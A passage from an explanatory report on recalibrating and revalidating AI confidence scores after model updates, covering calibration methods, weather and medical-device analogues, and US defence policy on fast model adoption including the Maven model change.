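$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The effect is to raise the odds to the power $1/T$. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1). A $T$ below 1 moves scores away from 0.5 instead of towards it.

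In the worked example with two versions, Version 2's answers marked 0.9 were right 80% of the time, and those marked 0.6 were right 60% of the time. A temperature of about 1.58 moves 0.9 to 0.8, but it also moves 0.6 to 0.56, although 0.6 was correct. Platt scaling avoids this with a second number:

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a \operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

With $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.18$, the formula changes a score of 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. Temperature scaling is the special case where $b = 0$.

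In histogram binning, which needs no formula, the integrator sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression is similar but never maps a higher score to a lower accuracy. Suppose an aid gives 20 answers each at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 14, 18 and 16 are right. Histogram binning with one bin per score would change the scores to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, reversing the order of the last two groups. Isotonic regression would merge those two groups and give both a score of 0.85 (34 right out of 40).

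### How many marked answers each method needs

A recalibration map is fitted to data, so it can fit the noise in a small sample. Khan and Misri (2026), two Intel researchers, measured this in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. They used Laya, a small classification model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They sorted 1,065 questions, such as which department should handle a support ticket, into four groups by type and number of options, and fitted a separate map for each group. Without any correction, the groups' ECEs averaged 0.143.

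| Method | ECE on the answers used for fitting | ECE on other answers | Marked answers per group for a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.078 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.046 | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.076 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 | 80 |

A "clear gain" here means cutting the original error by at least 35%. Histogram binning and isotonic regression look perfectly calibrated on the answers used to fit them, because they reproduce the accuracies in that sample. On other answers they do no better than a single temperature. An integrator should therefore judge a map only on answers that were not used to fit it. Khan and Misri split their data into five parts and tested on each part a map fitted to the other four.

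Isotonic regression did worst in small groups. In a group of 25 questions, every score it produced was exactly 0 or 1, so an aid would have presented some answers as certain based on only a few cases. Platt scaling can also fail when nearly all the scores are close to 1, because the fitting routine can produce a slope that is far too large. In one case the slope reached 79,820. Limiting the size of each step in the routine prevented this.

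With 40 or more marked answers per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling. The exact numbers come from one small model and questions that another language model wrote and labelled, so they are only rough guides for a staff section. The general preference for smooth functions has wider support, because *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, also found that they outperform methods based on bins.

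### Verbalised scores that cluster on a few values

Temperature scaling is the usual first choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as the simplest and most effective method, citing Guo and colleagues' 2017 calibration paper. But that recommendation comes from classifiers that give a probability for every option. Most staff tools on closed models will have only a verbalised score, and temperature scaling has a serious weakness with such scores.

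A score above 0.5 has positive log-odds, and dividing them by $T$ leaves them positive, so no temperature can bring the score below 0.5. When a model states more than 50% confidence in every answer but is right only a quarter of the time, its ECE stays above 0.25 whatever the temperature. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proved this and tested it on eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 3 1B, which was right on 25.5% of a set of school science questions, had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature lowered it only to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

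The same limit appeared in 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. Where accuracy was well above 50%, temperature scaling often did as well as Platt scaling. For Qwen2.5-3B on the science questions, the two methods gave ECEs of 0.014 and 0.015. A buyer can't know in advance that an aid's accuracy will stay above 50% on hard questions in a new domain, so Platt scaling is the safer default for verbalised scores.

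Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small Llama model's verbalised scores on general-knowledge questions had an ECE of 0.568. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302, histogram binning to 0.147, isotonic regression to 0.075 and Platt scaling to 0.008. On the multiple-choice set MMLU, temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026), and histogram binning made calibration worse. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used larger fitting sets. In that study, the choice among Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, but temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

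Verbalised scores also take few distinct values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked six models for scores from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Recalibration maps old scores to new ones, so it cannot separate two answers that started with the same score. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that a score with four values still offers only four thresholds after recalibration. Isotonic regression can leave even fewer because it merges neighbouring values. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to 5, and sometimes to one, whereas Platt scaling kept them all.

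If half of an aid's answers have a score of 0.9 and staff have time to check a quarter of them, recalibration can't help staff choose which ones, because it gives every answer scored 0.9 the same new score. They need a finer score, such as the average across several phrasings of the question, or an average of the possible score digits weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

### One map for everything, or several?

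A single recalibration map can make scores worse when different kinds of question need opposite corrections. Average confidence was 22 percentage points above accuracy on Laya's questions with twelve options, but 5 points below on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the ECE over all the questions was only 0.073. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the questions, the ECE rose to 0.173. With a separate temperature for each group, it fell to 0.039.

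The aid that labels vehicle movements has the same problem in the quiet sector. A map that keeps scores in order cannot lower the score of its "preparation" answers from 0.80 to the correct 0.31 while raising the score of its "routine" answers from 0.68 to the correct 0.95. If the integrator fits a separate map for each kind of answer, both scores become correct and the "routine" answers rank above the "preparation" answers, which raises the AUROC from 0.15 to 0.85.

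Separate maps need marked answers in every group, which limits how finely a section can divide its questions. They also make a single threshold more useful, as Laya shows. Khan and Misri looked for the lowest threshold that would keep errors among accepted answers to 10%. With the original scores, a single threshold accepted 6.9% of answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. With the recalibrated scores, it accepted 46.3%, and 10.5% of those were wrong. Keeping the original scores and setting a different threshold for each group worked almost as well, but staff would then have to remember several thresholds instead of one that means the same thing for every question.

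A map fitted on one kind of text may only partly work on another. To test this, Khan and Misri fitted maps on clean text and applied them to the same questions after altering the text in six ways, including adding typing errors, removing punctuation and cutting off the second half. The worst alteration, putting everything in capitals, reduced accuracy from 68% to 50%.

| Text in capitals | Original Laya | A version fine-tuned on similar questions |
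|---|---|---|
| ECE without a map | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| With a map fitted on clean text | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| With a map fitted on text in capitals | 0.116 | 0.091 |

The clean-text map gave the original model 63% of the improvement that a map fitted on the altered text would have given, but it gave the fine-tuned version only 38%. The old map therefore still helped both models, unlike in the experiment by Zollo and colleagues, where a map from one maths dataset made scores worse on another. Many military messages are in capitals, so even this simple alteration could matter to a staff.

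A recalibration map fitted to one version of a model doesn't reliably work for another either. Across 30 retrained versions of Laya, one group of questions needed anything from almost no correction to a doubling of the temperature already in use. Khan and Misri advise fitting a new map for each version.

### Refitting after a version change

The most complete test of recalibration across version changes is Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), in which twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese essays that Brazilian students had written as practice for the national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A pass mark for essays works like an acceptance threshold for confidence scores, since a shift in the scores changes which essays pass.

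The models differed enormously in how strict they were. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below, although all twelve had a similar correlation with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). All five version changes shifted the average by more than chance could explain:

| Version change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
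| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which strictness changes but agreement with human scores does not. That prediction failed because agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before it could score a second set of essays in English.

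Sunkavalli then tested a simple monitor that scores the same 20 essays with both versions and checks for an average difference. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of tests. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Because the monitor only compares scores, it can detect a shift without an answer key, but correcting the shift requires one.

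Sunkavalli tested the corrections by fitting them to human-scored anchor essays and measuring the error on other essays, averaged over the models. The typical error (root-mean-square) was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each model's average difference from the human scores reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear equating, which adjusts the spread of the scores as well as their average, reduced it to 154, but this was not clearly better than subtracting the average difference. Matching the whole distribution of scores, percentile by percentile, did worse (178) because it overfitted the 100 anchor essays.

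Most of the gain came from the first ten essays, and after that the error hardly fell. The remaining error comes from essays that the model and the human scorers rank differently, which shifting or stretching the scale cannot fix. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper models, misclassified 57% of all essays, nearly all of them by failing essays that had passed. With an offset fitted on 100 anchors, it still misclassified 26% of all essays, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without human help.

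The correction worked much better for averages than for individual scores. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' average score would have fallen by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. Fitting a new offset for each version removes this false decline on average, and 95% of schools using 100 anchors would get within 13 points of the true change. A staff section tracking the average quality of its reports could therefore use recalibrated scores with some confidence, even where it couldn't rely on them to accept or reject a particular report.

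These tests of remedies were exploratory. The human scores came from online marking services that give no information about their markers, so some of the remaining error may come from the markers. The offsets also depended on the scoring instructions, so an integrator who changes the prompt needs a new offset. For some models, replacing five separate marks with one overall mark moved scores by more than half a standard deviation.

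Mapping the new version's scores onto the old version's scale would let users keep the old thresholds, but it is no substitute for testing the new scores against known answers. Zhang and Yang fitted maps on 40 research proposals to predict new ratings from old ones. The maps helped a little for the Qwen update but made predictions worse for Gemma, where one map increased the average error from 1.01 to 1.33 rating points. For Mistral, the same kind of map reduced the error to 0.06, but only because the new version gave almost every proposal the same rating. A map between versions can therefore be very accurate even when the new scores are useless.

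### How weather services handle the same problem

Weather services have corrected their models' forecasts statistically for decades, and must cope with regular upgrades to those models. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal solution as running the latest version on past weather, so that the service can fit its corrections to many years of that version's errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this routinely. According to its *Detailed model description*, the current version's first live forecasts and first re-run forecasts, which cover the past 20 years, both date from May 13, 2026. Corrections based only on recent live forecasts take less computing, but they often get worse for a while after an upgrade. *Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts* (Hagedorn, 2008)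 found that 30 days of live forecasts were nearly as good as re-run ones for correcting temperature forecasts a day or two ahead, but much worse at longer range.

A staff section can copy the method by keeping its past questions with their verified answers and asking each new model version all of those questions. This is cheap by comparison, since Sunkavalli's audit of more than 110,000 model calls cost about $460. But a staff often lacks verified outcomes, whereas a weather service soon learns the actual temperature at every station. The outcomes of past crises may also already be in a language model's training data.

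### Correcting for a new domain without new answers

A section that has just moved to a new region has plenty of new questions but no verified answers to them. It can still adjust its old calibration cases by giving more weight to those that resemble the new questions. If $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ are how often a question like $x$ comes up in each place, the weight of a case is

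$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

In the earlier example, half the answers marked 0.8 were about road movement (95% right) and half were about river crossings (65% right). If 90% of such answers in the new region are about river crossings, each old river case gets a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and each old road case a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted accuracy is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.65 = 68\%$, so the aid should print 0.68.

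This works only if the aid is as accurate on river questions in the new region as in the old one. Enemy decoys, or a type of bridge that the aid handles badly, would break that assumption. Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases, commonly measured as $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For 100 old cases, half of each kind, this gives 61. Weighting cannot help if nothing in the old set resembles the new questions.

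In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to conformal prediction, which replaces the single score with a set of possible answers. The ordinary method starts with calibration questions whose answers are known. For each one, it computes $S_i$, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. It then sets a cut-off $q$ that about 90% of these values don't exceed. For a new question, the set contains every option with a probability of at least $1 - q$, or 0.3 if $q$ is 0.7. As long as the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same population, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

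In a new domain that guarantee fails, so Lin and colleagues weight the calibration cases. Another program turns each question into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell old questions from new ones. An old question that the classifier easily mistakes for a new one gets a high weight. The cut-off is now the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} w_i}{\sum_i w_i + \lambda} \ge 0.9,$$

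where $\lambda$ is the largest weight and acts as a safety margin. When a few cases carry most of the weight, $\lambda$ becomes a large part of the total and the sets grow. From the bounds in the paper, it follows that with an effective sample size below 9 no cut-off can satisfy the condition, so the method returns every option. At 81 or above this can't happen.

The researchers tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions with six options, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for 272 pairs in all. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model and reduced the shortfalls, mostly where they had been worst, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. Some pairs still missed the target because the method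 guarantees only 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the model behaves in the two domains. Nobody can measure that gap without correct answers from the new domain.

Staff could accept an answer when it is the only one in its set and check it when the set is larger. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so sets with a single answer may be wrong more than one time in ten. The version that Lin and colleagues tested also needs a probability for each option, which many closed models don't return, and they haven't extended it to open-ended text. The method seems most useful as a temporary measure for an aid that runs on an open model and sorts reports into fixed categories, until the section has verified some answers of its own.

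### What a new map cannot restore

When the integrator maps Version 2's 0.9 to 0.8, its ECE on the 100 questions falls from 0.09 to zero and its Brier score from 0.177 to 0.168. The AUROC stays at 0.55 because all 90 answers with that score move together. Shen proves that staff can select the same groups of answers by choosing a threshold before or after any strictly increasing map.

Suppose the staff have time for 50 checks, which let only 5 errors through with Version 1. With the recalibrated Version 2, they check the 10 answers marked 0.6 and 40 of those marked 0.8, but the scores give them no basis for choosing which 40. The 50 answers they accept unchecked will contain about 10 errors. To get back to 5 errors, they must check 75 answers. Recalibration is still worth doing, because staff who kept to the old rule would let 18 errors through. But Version 2 still requires 25 more checks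 than Version 1 for the same number of errors, because it ranks the answers less well and recalibration can't fix the ranking.

The new number is uncertain too. With 72 right answers out of 90, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Staff who see "0.80" may take the score as more exact than that.

To improve the ranking, the aid needs information that the score doesn't contain. Fitting a separate map for each topic adds some of this information if the aid is better at one topic than another. On Laya, fitting a map for each group improved the overall order of the answers, although the order within each group stayed the same. Agreement across repeated samples may add more, and with an open model the integrator can train a separate predictor on the model's internal activity. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) recommends an order-preserving map when a threshold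 or a checking queue can take only one score and someone has already validated that score's ranking. After an update, nobody has validated the new version's ranking, so the integrator should measure its AUROC before fitting a map.

### When to stop showing the score

The case for removing a score is clearest on a topic where it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, as in the biomedical study where the AUROC was close to 0.5. Recalibration can make such a score look excellent. After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B had a good ECE of 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, so the new scores give readers little information beyond the model's overall accuracy of about 25%. It would be more honest to state that accuracy once, in a line such as "on this topic, about one answer in four is right", than to print a slightly different number beside every answer.

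Staff can sometimes still use a model's answers when its AUROC is low. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B was right on 89% of the science questions with an AUROC of 0.509, so its scores barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. If staff can tolerate an error rate of 11%, they can accept all its answers on such questions. Otherwise they have to check them all.

An integrator can also set a rule in advance for when to act on a score. Shen's procedure looks for a threshold at which the error rate among accepted answers is below a chosen limit with 95% confidence, and returns no threshold if the data can't support one. With 200 calibration questions and a limit of 20%, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set got a threshold, and with a limit of 10%, none did. This is partly because the sample is small. Version 1's answers at 0.9 were well calibrated, with 45 out of 50 right,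 but at 95% confidence their error rate could still be almost 20%. When the procedure returns no threshold, people check every answer, which Shen argues is the right default where errors have serious consequences.

These thresholds are valid only for the kind of question used to set them. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to questions about common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. So a section that moves to a new domain, or learns that the vendor has replaced the model, has good reason to hide the score until it has run the anchor set. Without a score, staff might judge answers by their tone and length, which Steyvers and colleagues found to be a poor guide. The aid could instead show a notice that confidence on this topic is untested and that staff should check every answer.

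## Should each new version be revalidated before it is used?

When a section hides the score after an update, someone must decide which tests the new version has to pass before the score is shown again. Recalibration means running the anchor set, fitting a new calibration map and showing the corrected scores. Revalidation also tests whether the aid and its users still perform the task well enough. Suppose a new calibration map correctly lowers 0.9 to 0.8 for answers about bridges. Only a test with people would show whether officers keep accepting those answers out of habit, or whether the new version takes longer to reply than a convoy can wait.

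### What the 30-day requirement says

In a January 9, 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of Defense (rebranded the Department of War by executive order), directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors so that the department can deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models.

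The order covers what the office and the vendors must make possible, and doesn't require every unit to switch by day 30. But Hegseth also wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", so a unit that kept an old version for a six-month trial would go against the policy.

The memorandum is less clear about testing. It calls for removing "blockers" to a list that includes data sharing, security authorisations, and "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean removing whatever slows testing, or treating testing itself as something that slows deployment. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. A monthly board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, so it could probably waive an internal rule that every version be revalidated.

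Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on these measures. An overconfident aid could score well on use, because people who check fewer answers can get through more of them. The memorandum doesn't mention calibration, but it orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and makes them another primary criterion for buying models. The office could add a calibration benchmark in the same way.

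Thirty days would be very fast by past standards. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its cloud for top-secret work. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models. They arrived on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Adding a vendor probably takes longer than updating a model already in place, so these delays don't rule out a 30-day update.

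### What existing rules require after a change

The clearest US rule on retesting is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior-level review before development, as 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* notes. It also requires new testing when a system changes after its operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. This includes regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests to see whether a change has broken anything, and an anchor set can be used to check a confidence score in the same way.

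The directive wouldn't normally apply to an aid that answers questions about roads and bridges, because the aid is not a weapon system, but broader principles do apply. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and NATO used almost the same words in its 2021 AI strategy. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for the safe use of AI throughout a system's life.

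These principles support retesting after an update, but a commander can't tell from them whether a new model under an old name counts as a change, or how many cases to test. The US principles may also carry less weight now, since Hegseth's memorandum requires the department's existing AI guidance to conform to it.

Security approval is separate from calibration. Vincent reports that all three models on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5, which lets them handle sensitive unclassified data. A model can meet that standard and still be wrong on 30% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence score of 0.9.

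### The model change in Maven

The Maven Smart System gathers battlefield data and identifies targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and the software company Palantir has long been the main industry partner. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that more than 100,000 personnel use it.

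Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Maven used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the data it collected. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted models it could use for all lawful purposes. On February 27, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that by March 20 a Marine Corps colonel had said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

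The wider department gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models". On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of the overall change was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

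Officials have released little about how they tested the replacements. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes formal tests that began in early March to see which models 25 of the department's "power users" preferred. Michael later said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

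User preferences and speed matter, but they don't measure how often the answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to trust longer explanations more, even when the answers are no better. A panel of 25 experienced users could therefore prefer a model whose mistakes are harder to notice.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. That may well be true of the service, but a loss of calibration wouldn't interrupt it. The software would keep producing answers, and more of the accepted ones would be wrong.

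Sankar also said that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, and that the users who build applications choose among them. Two applications in Maven could therefore run on different models, and if both showed confidence scores, each would need its own calibration map. The public accounts of the change don't describe any confidence scores, so Maven is evidence that a military aid can change models within months, but not that its users lost a calibrated score.

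### How medical regulators handle planned changes

Makers of medical software had a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device before it goes on sale, and a significant change normally requires another review, which is slow for a maker that wants to retrain its model every year. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker states what it will change and how it will test each change. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

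FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a maker's plan for updates have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, and states the result each test must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If an update fails a test, the maker can't release it under the plan.

Suppose a program that predicts kidney injury overestimates the risk as injuries become rarer. A plan could let the maker recalibrate it each year on the previous year's patients, provided the new calibration map reduces the error on patients it wasn't fitted to. Predicting heart failure as well would be a new use and would need its own review.

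The main attraction for a military staff is that people choose the pass mark before they see the results. Otherwise, officers who want the updated model may be tempted to call a poor result good enough. A plan for a bridge aid could require the score to stay hidden unless, after recalibration, fewer than 12.5% of the answers above the acceptance threshold are wrong. That limit matches the earlier threshold of 0.875, which is based on one error being as bad as eight checks.

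The comparison is limited because a device maker controls its own model and can describe the next change, whereas an integrator using a closed model usually learns about a change when the vendor announces it. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT would also be a much broader change than the specific, testable ones the FDA has in mind. So a staff plan would have to specify the test but not the change, and any model the vendor releases would have to pass that test on the same kinds of question.

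### The case for testing every version

The argument for testing before use can be set out in five premises.

1. Staff act on answers above the acceptance threshold without checking them.
2. They should do so only if the error rate among those answers is low enough for the stakes.
3. A new version can raise that error rate, even if it is more accurate overall.
4. Neither the old version's results nor the vendor's release documents show what the new rate is.
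5. A test on labelled cases from the staff's own work can show it, and costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent.

Staff should therefore test each new version's scores before relying on them, and recalibrate if necessary. The case for revalidation depends on a sixth premise, that people may respond to the new version in ways that make the finished work worse even when its scores are calibrated. The game with Marvin supports this premise, since players did worse after an update that made Marvin more accurate but changed where its errors occurred.

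The first two premises describe how staff use a score and are hard to dispute. The third is only that an update can do harm, and the measured changes vary widely. Accept shares in peer review fell by up to 71 points, while no update in Hsiao's comparison moved the ECE by more than five points. The fourth holds as long as vendors publish no calibration figures for the kind of question the staff ask.

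The fifth premise is the most open to doubt, and an example shows what it depends on. Suppose a section accepts 100 answers a week without checking them, and an update lowers their accuracy from 90% to 80%. If each error counts as eight checks, accepting the answers is now equivalent to doing 160 checks a week. Checking them all would take 100, so knowing about the change saves the equivalent of 60 checks a week. If one update in four lowers accuracy this much, a test that always detects the drop saves the equivalent of 15 checks a week on average.

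Labelling 300 new cases might take as much work as 300 checks, and the section would need 20 weeks to save that much work. With a new model every month, it would never do so. But if the section reuses its anchor set and marking the new answers takes only as much work as 30 checks, the test saves that much work in two weeks. If only one update in twenty is harmful, that becomes ten weeks, and a section with monthly updates would spend more work than it saved if it ran the test on its own. Ten sections that shared one test would still save work overall.

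These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for testing depends on how often updates are harmful, which nobody has measured for staff tools. They also show why it makes sense for a central office to build the anchor set and run it once for everyone who asks similar questions.

### The cost of keeping an older model

Delaying a new version also has risks. Michael criticized the old arrangement because the Pentagon relied on a single model, which could have fallen behind its competitors. Hegseth went further and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no evidence that this is generally true, but in some cases an older model is clearly worse.

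With version 1 in the worked example, staff made 50 checks per 100 answers and still missed 5 errors. Suppose a new version is right 95% of the time on the same questions. Staff could accept all its answers without checking, whatever their scores, and still have 5 errors per 100. While they tested it, they would keep making 50 checks per 100 answers that the new version would make unnecessary. The case for waiting therefore weakens as the improvement grows, even if the new scores are badly calibrated.

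This is a good argument against delaying the model, but a much weaker one against withholding its confidence scores. The memorandum requires fast access to models but doesn't require a score with each answer. Under the 30-day policy, a unit could therefore install the new version on time and show its answers without scores until somebody had tested it.

But withholding the score assumes that staff can check the answers another way, and there may no longer be enough of them to do so. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If that person reviewed every strike separately, they would have about 14 seconds for each. A section staffed this way could not properly carry out an order to check everything. It would have to plan fewer strikes, bring people back or keep using a version it had already tested.

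Keeping the old version isn't always possible either. Vendors retire models, and Sunkavalli lost access to one in the middle of a study. A government can also order a change, as happened with Claude. The old version is therefore not a reliable permanent fallback, but the integrator can still test the new version without it, using questions with known answers. The integrator should save the old version's answers and scores while that version is available, so that a later comparison doesn't depend on the vendor.

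A second model from another vendor would be a better fallback, provided that staff have tested its confidence scores in advance. The Pentagon now has several vendors, which Michael wanted for other reasons, but testing a second model would take more work.

### Running both versions side by side

If the old version is still available, staff can keep using it while the new one answers the same questions in the background, with nobody acting on the new answers. This tests the new version on the section's current work, including any new region or type of report missing from the anchor set.

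Testing both versions on the same questions also reduces the amount of marking. Suppose they answer 300 questions and disagree on 36. Staff need to mark only those 36 to find out which version is more accurate, because when the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong. If the new version is right on 24, the old one on 10 and neither on 2, the new version has 14 more correct answers out of 300, so its accuracy is 4.7 percentage points higher. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in forty trials.

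Checking the answers on which the two versions disagree shows which version is more accurate, but not whether the new scores are calibrated. Both versions may give the same wrong answer, with the old one scoring it 0.6 and the new one 0.9. To find such cases, staff also have to check a random sample of the answers on which the versions agree. A side-by-side run still doesn't revalidate the aid, because the officers haven't yet worked with the new version.

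### What small tests miss

Even a careful test can miss the errors that matter most, so users who treat a pass as proof of safety may be worse off than users who know they haven't tested the aid. Suppose a new version makes a disastrous mistake on one question in a thousand. A test of 300 questions has only a 26% chance of catching even one such mistake. If the test finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

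Small tests also reject good versions. Suppose the unit shows the score only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 12.5% of accepted answers are wrong. In a test with 150 accepted answers, a version can have at most 11 errors and still pass. A new version with a true error rate of 10%, the same as the old one's, would pass only about one time in six, so the score would usually stay hidden even after a harmless update. To give that version an 80% chance of passing, the unit would need about 1,000 accepted answers with known outcomes.

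Loosening the pass mark wouldn't solve the problem, because it would let more bad versions through. The unit can instead treat the result as undecided and keep adding cases from its random checks. For rare and disastrous errors, a few dozen questions written to provoke them would be more useful than hundreds of ordinary ones. If even one such error is intolerable, a person should check the answer whatever its score.

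The amount of testing should also depend on what people do with the answers. Vincent reports that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil will support planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. Someone will usually notice an error in a travel form and can easily correct it, so random checks after the update are enough. Using the aid to plan routes for heavy vehicles justifies an anchor-set run before users see the score. If the aid helps choose targets, the case for full revalidation before use is strong, because accepting a wrong answer can kill people and the staff may never discover the error.

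A rule to revalidate every version would require a test after a trivial software change, but not when the section moves to a new region or the vendor changes the model without renaming it. Staff should therefore also keep running the anchor set on schedule.

### What a unit could do in 30 days

Consider an engineer unit with 300 labelled questions about roads and bridges. It has already run them twice on the old version and saved the results. When the vendor releases a new version, the month could go like this:

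| Days | Work | What the unit learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Run all 300 questions twice on the new version | Whether the scores have moved by more than they vary between runs |
| 4–8 | Mark the answers | Accuracy above the threshold, and how well the scores rank the answers |
| 9–10 | Fit a calibration map and test it on answers left out of the fitting | Whether the corrected scores are good enough to show |
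| 11–25 | Have 12 officers work through 25 cases each with the new version | How long the work takes, which errors get through, and whether officers misread the score |
| 26–30 | Decide how to use the new version, and brief the users | |

The first ten days cover recalibration. If 150 of the answers have a score of 0.9 and 120 of those are right, the true accuracy is probably between 73% and 86%. Even the top of that range is below the acceptance threshold of 87.5%, so the unit should stop accepting these answers unchecked. If 132 are right, the range is 82% to 92%, and the unit can't tell whether to accept them. It should keep checking them while it collects more cases.

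Three hundred cases are also enough to fit a smooth map such as Platt scaling, but not a reliable one for each topic. With ten topics, the unit might have 15 answers per topic above the threshold. If 12 of the 15 answers about river crossings are right, their true accuracy could be from 55% to 93%, so an officer who works only on river crossings would learn very little from the result.

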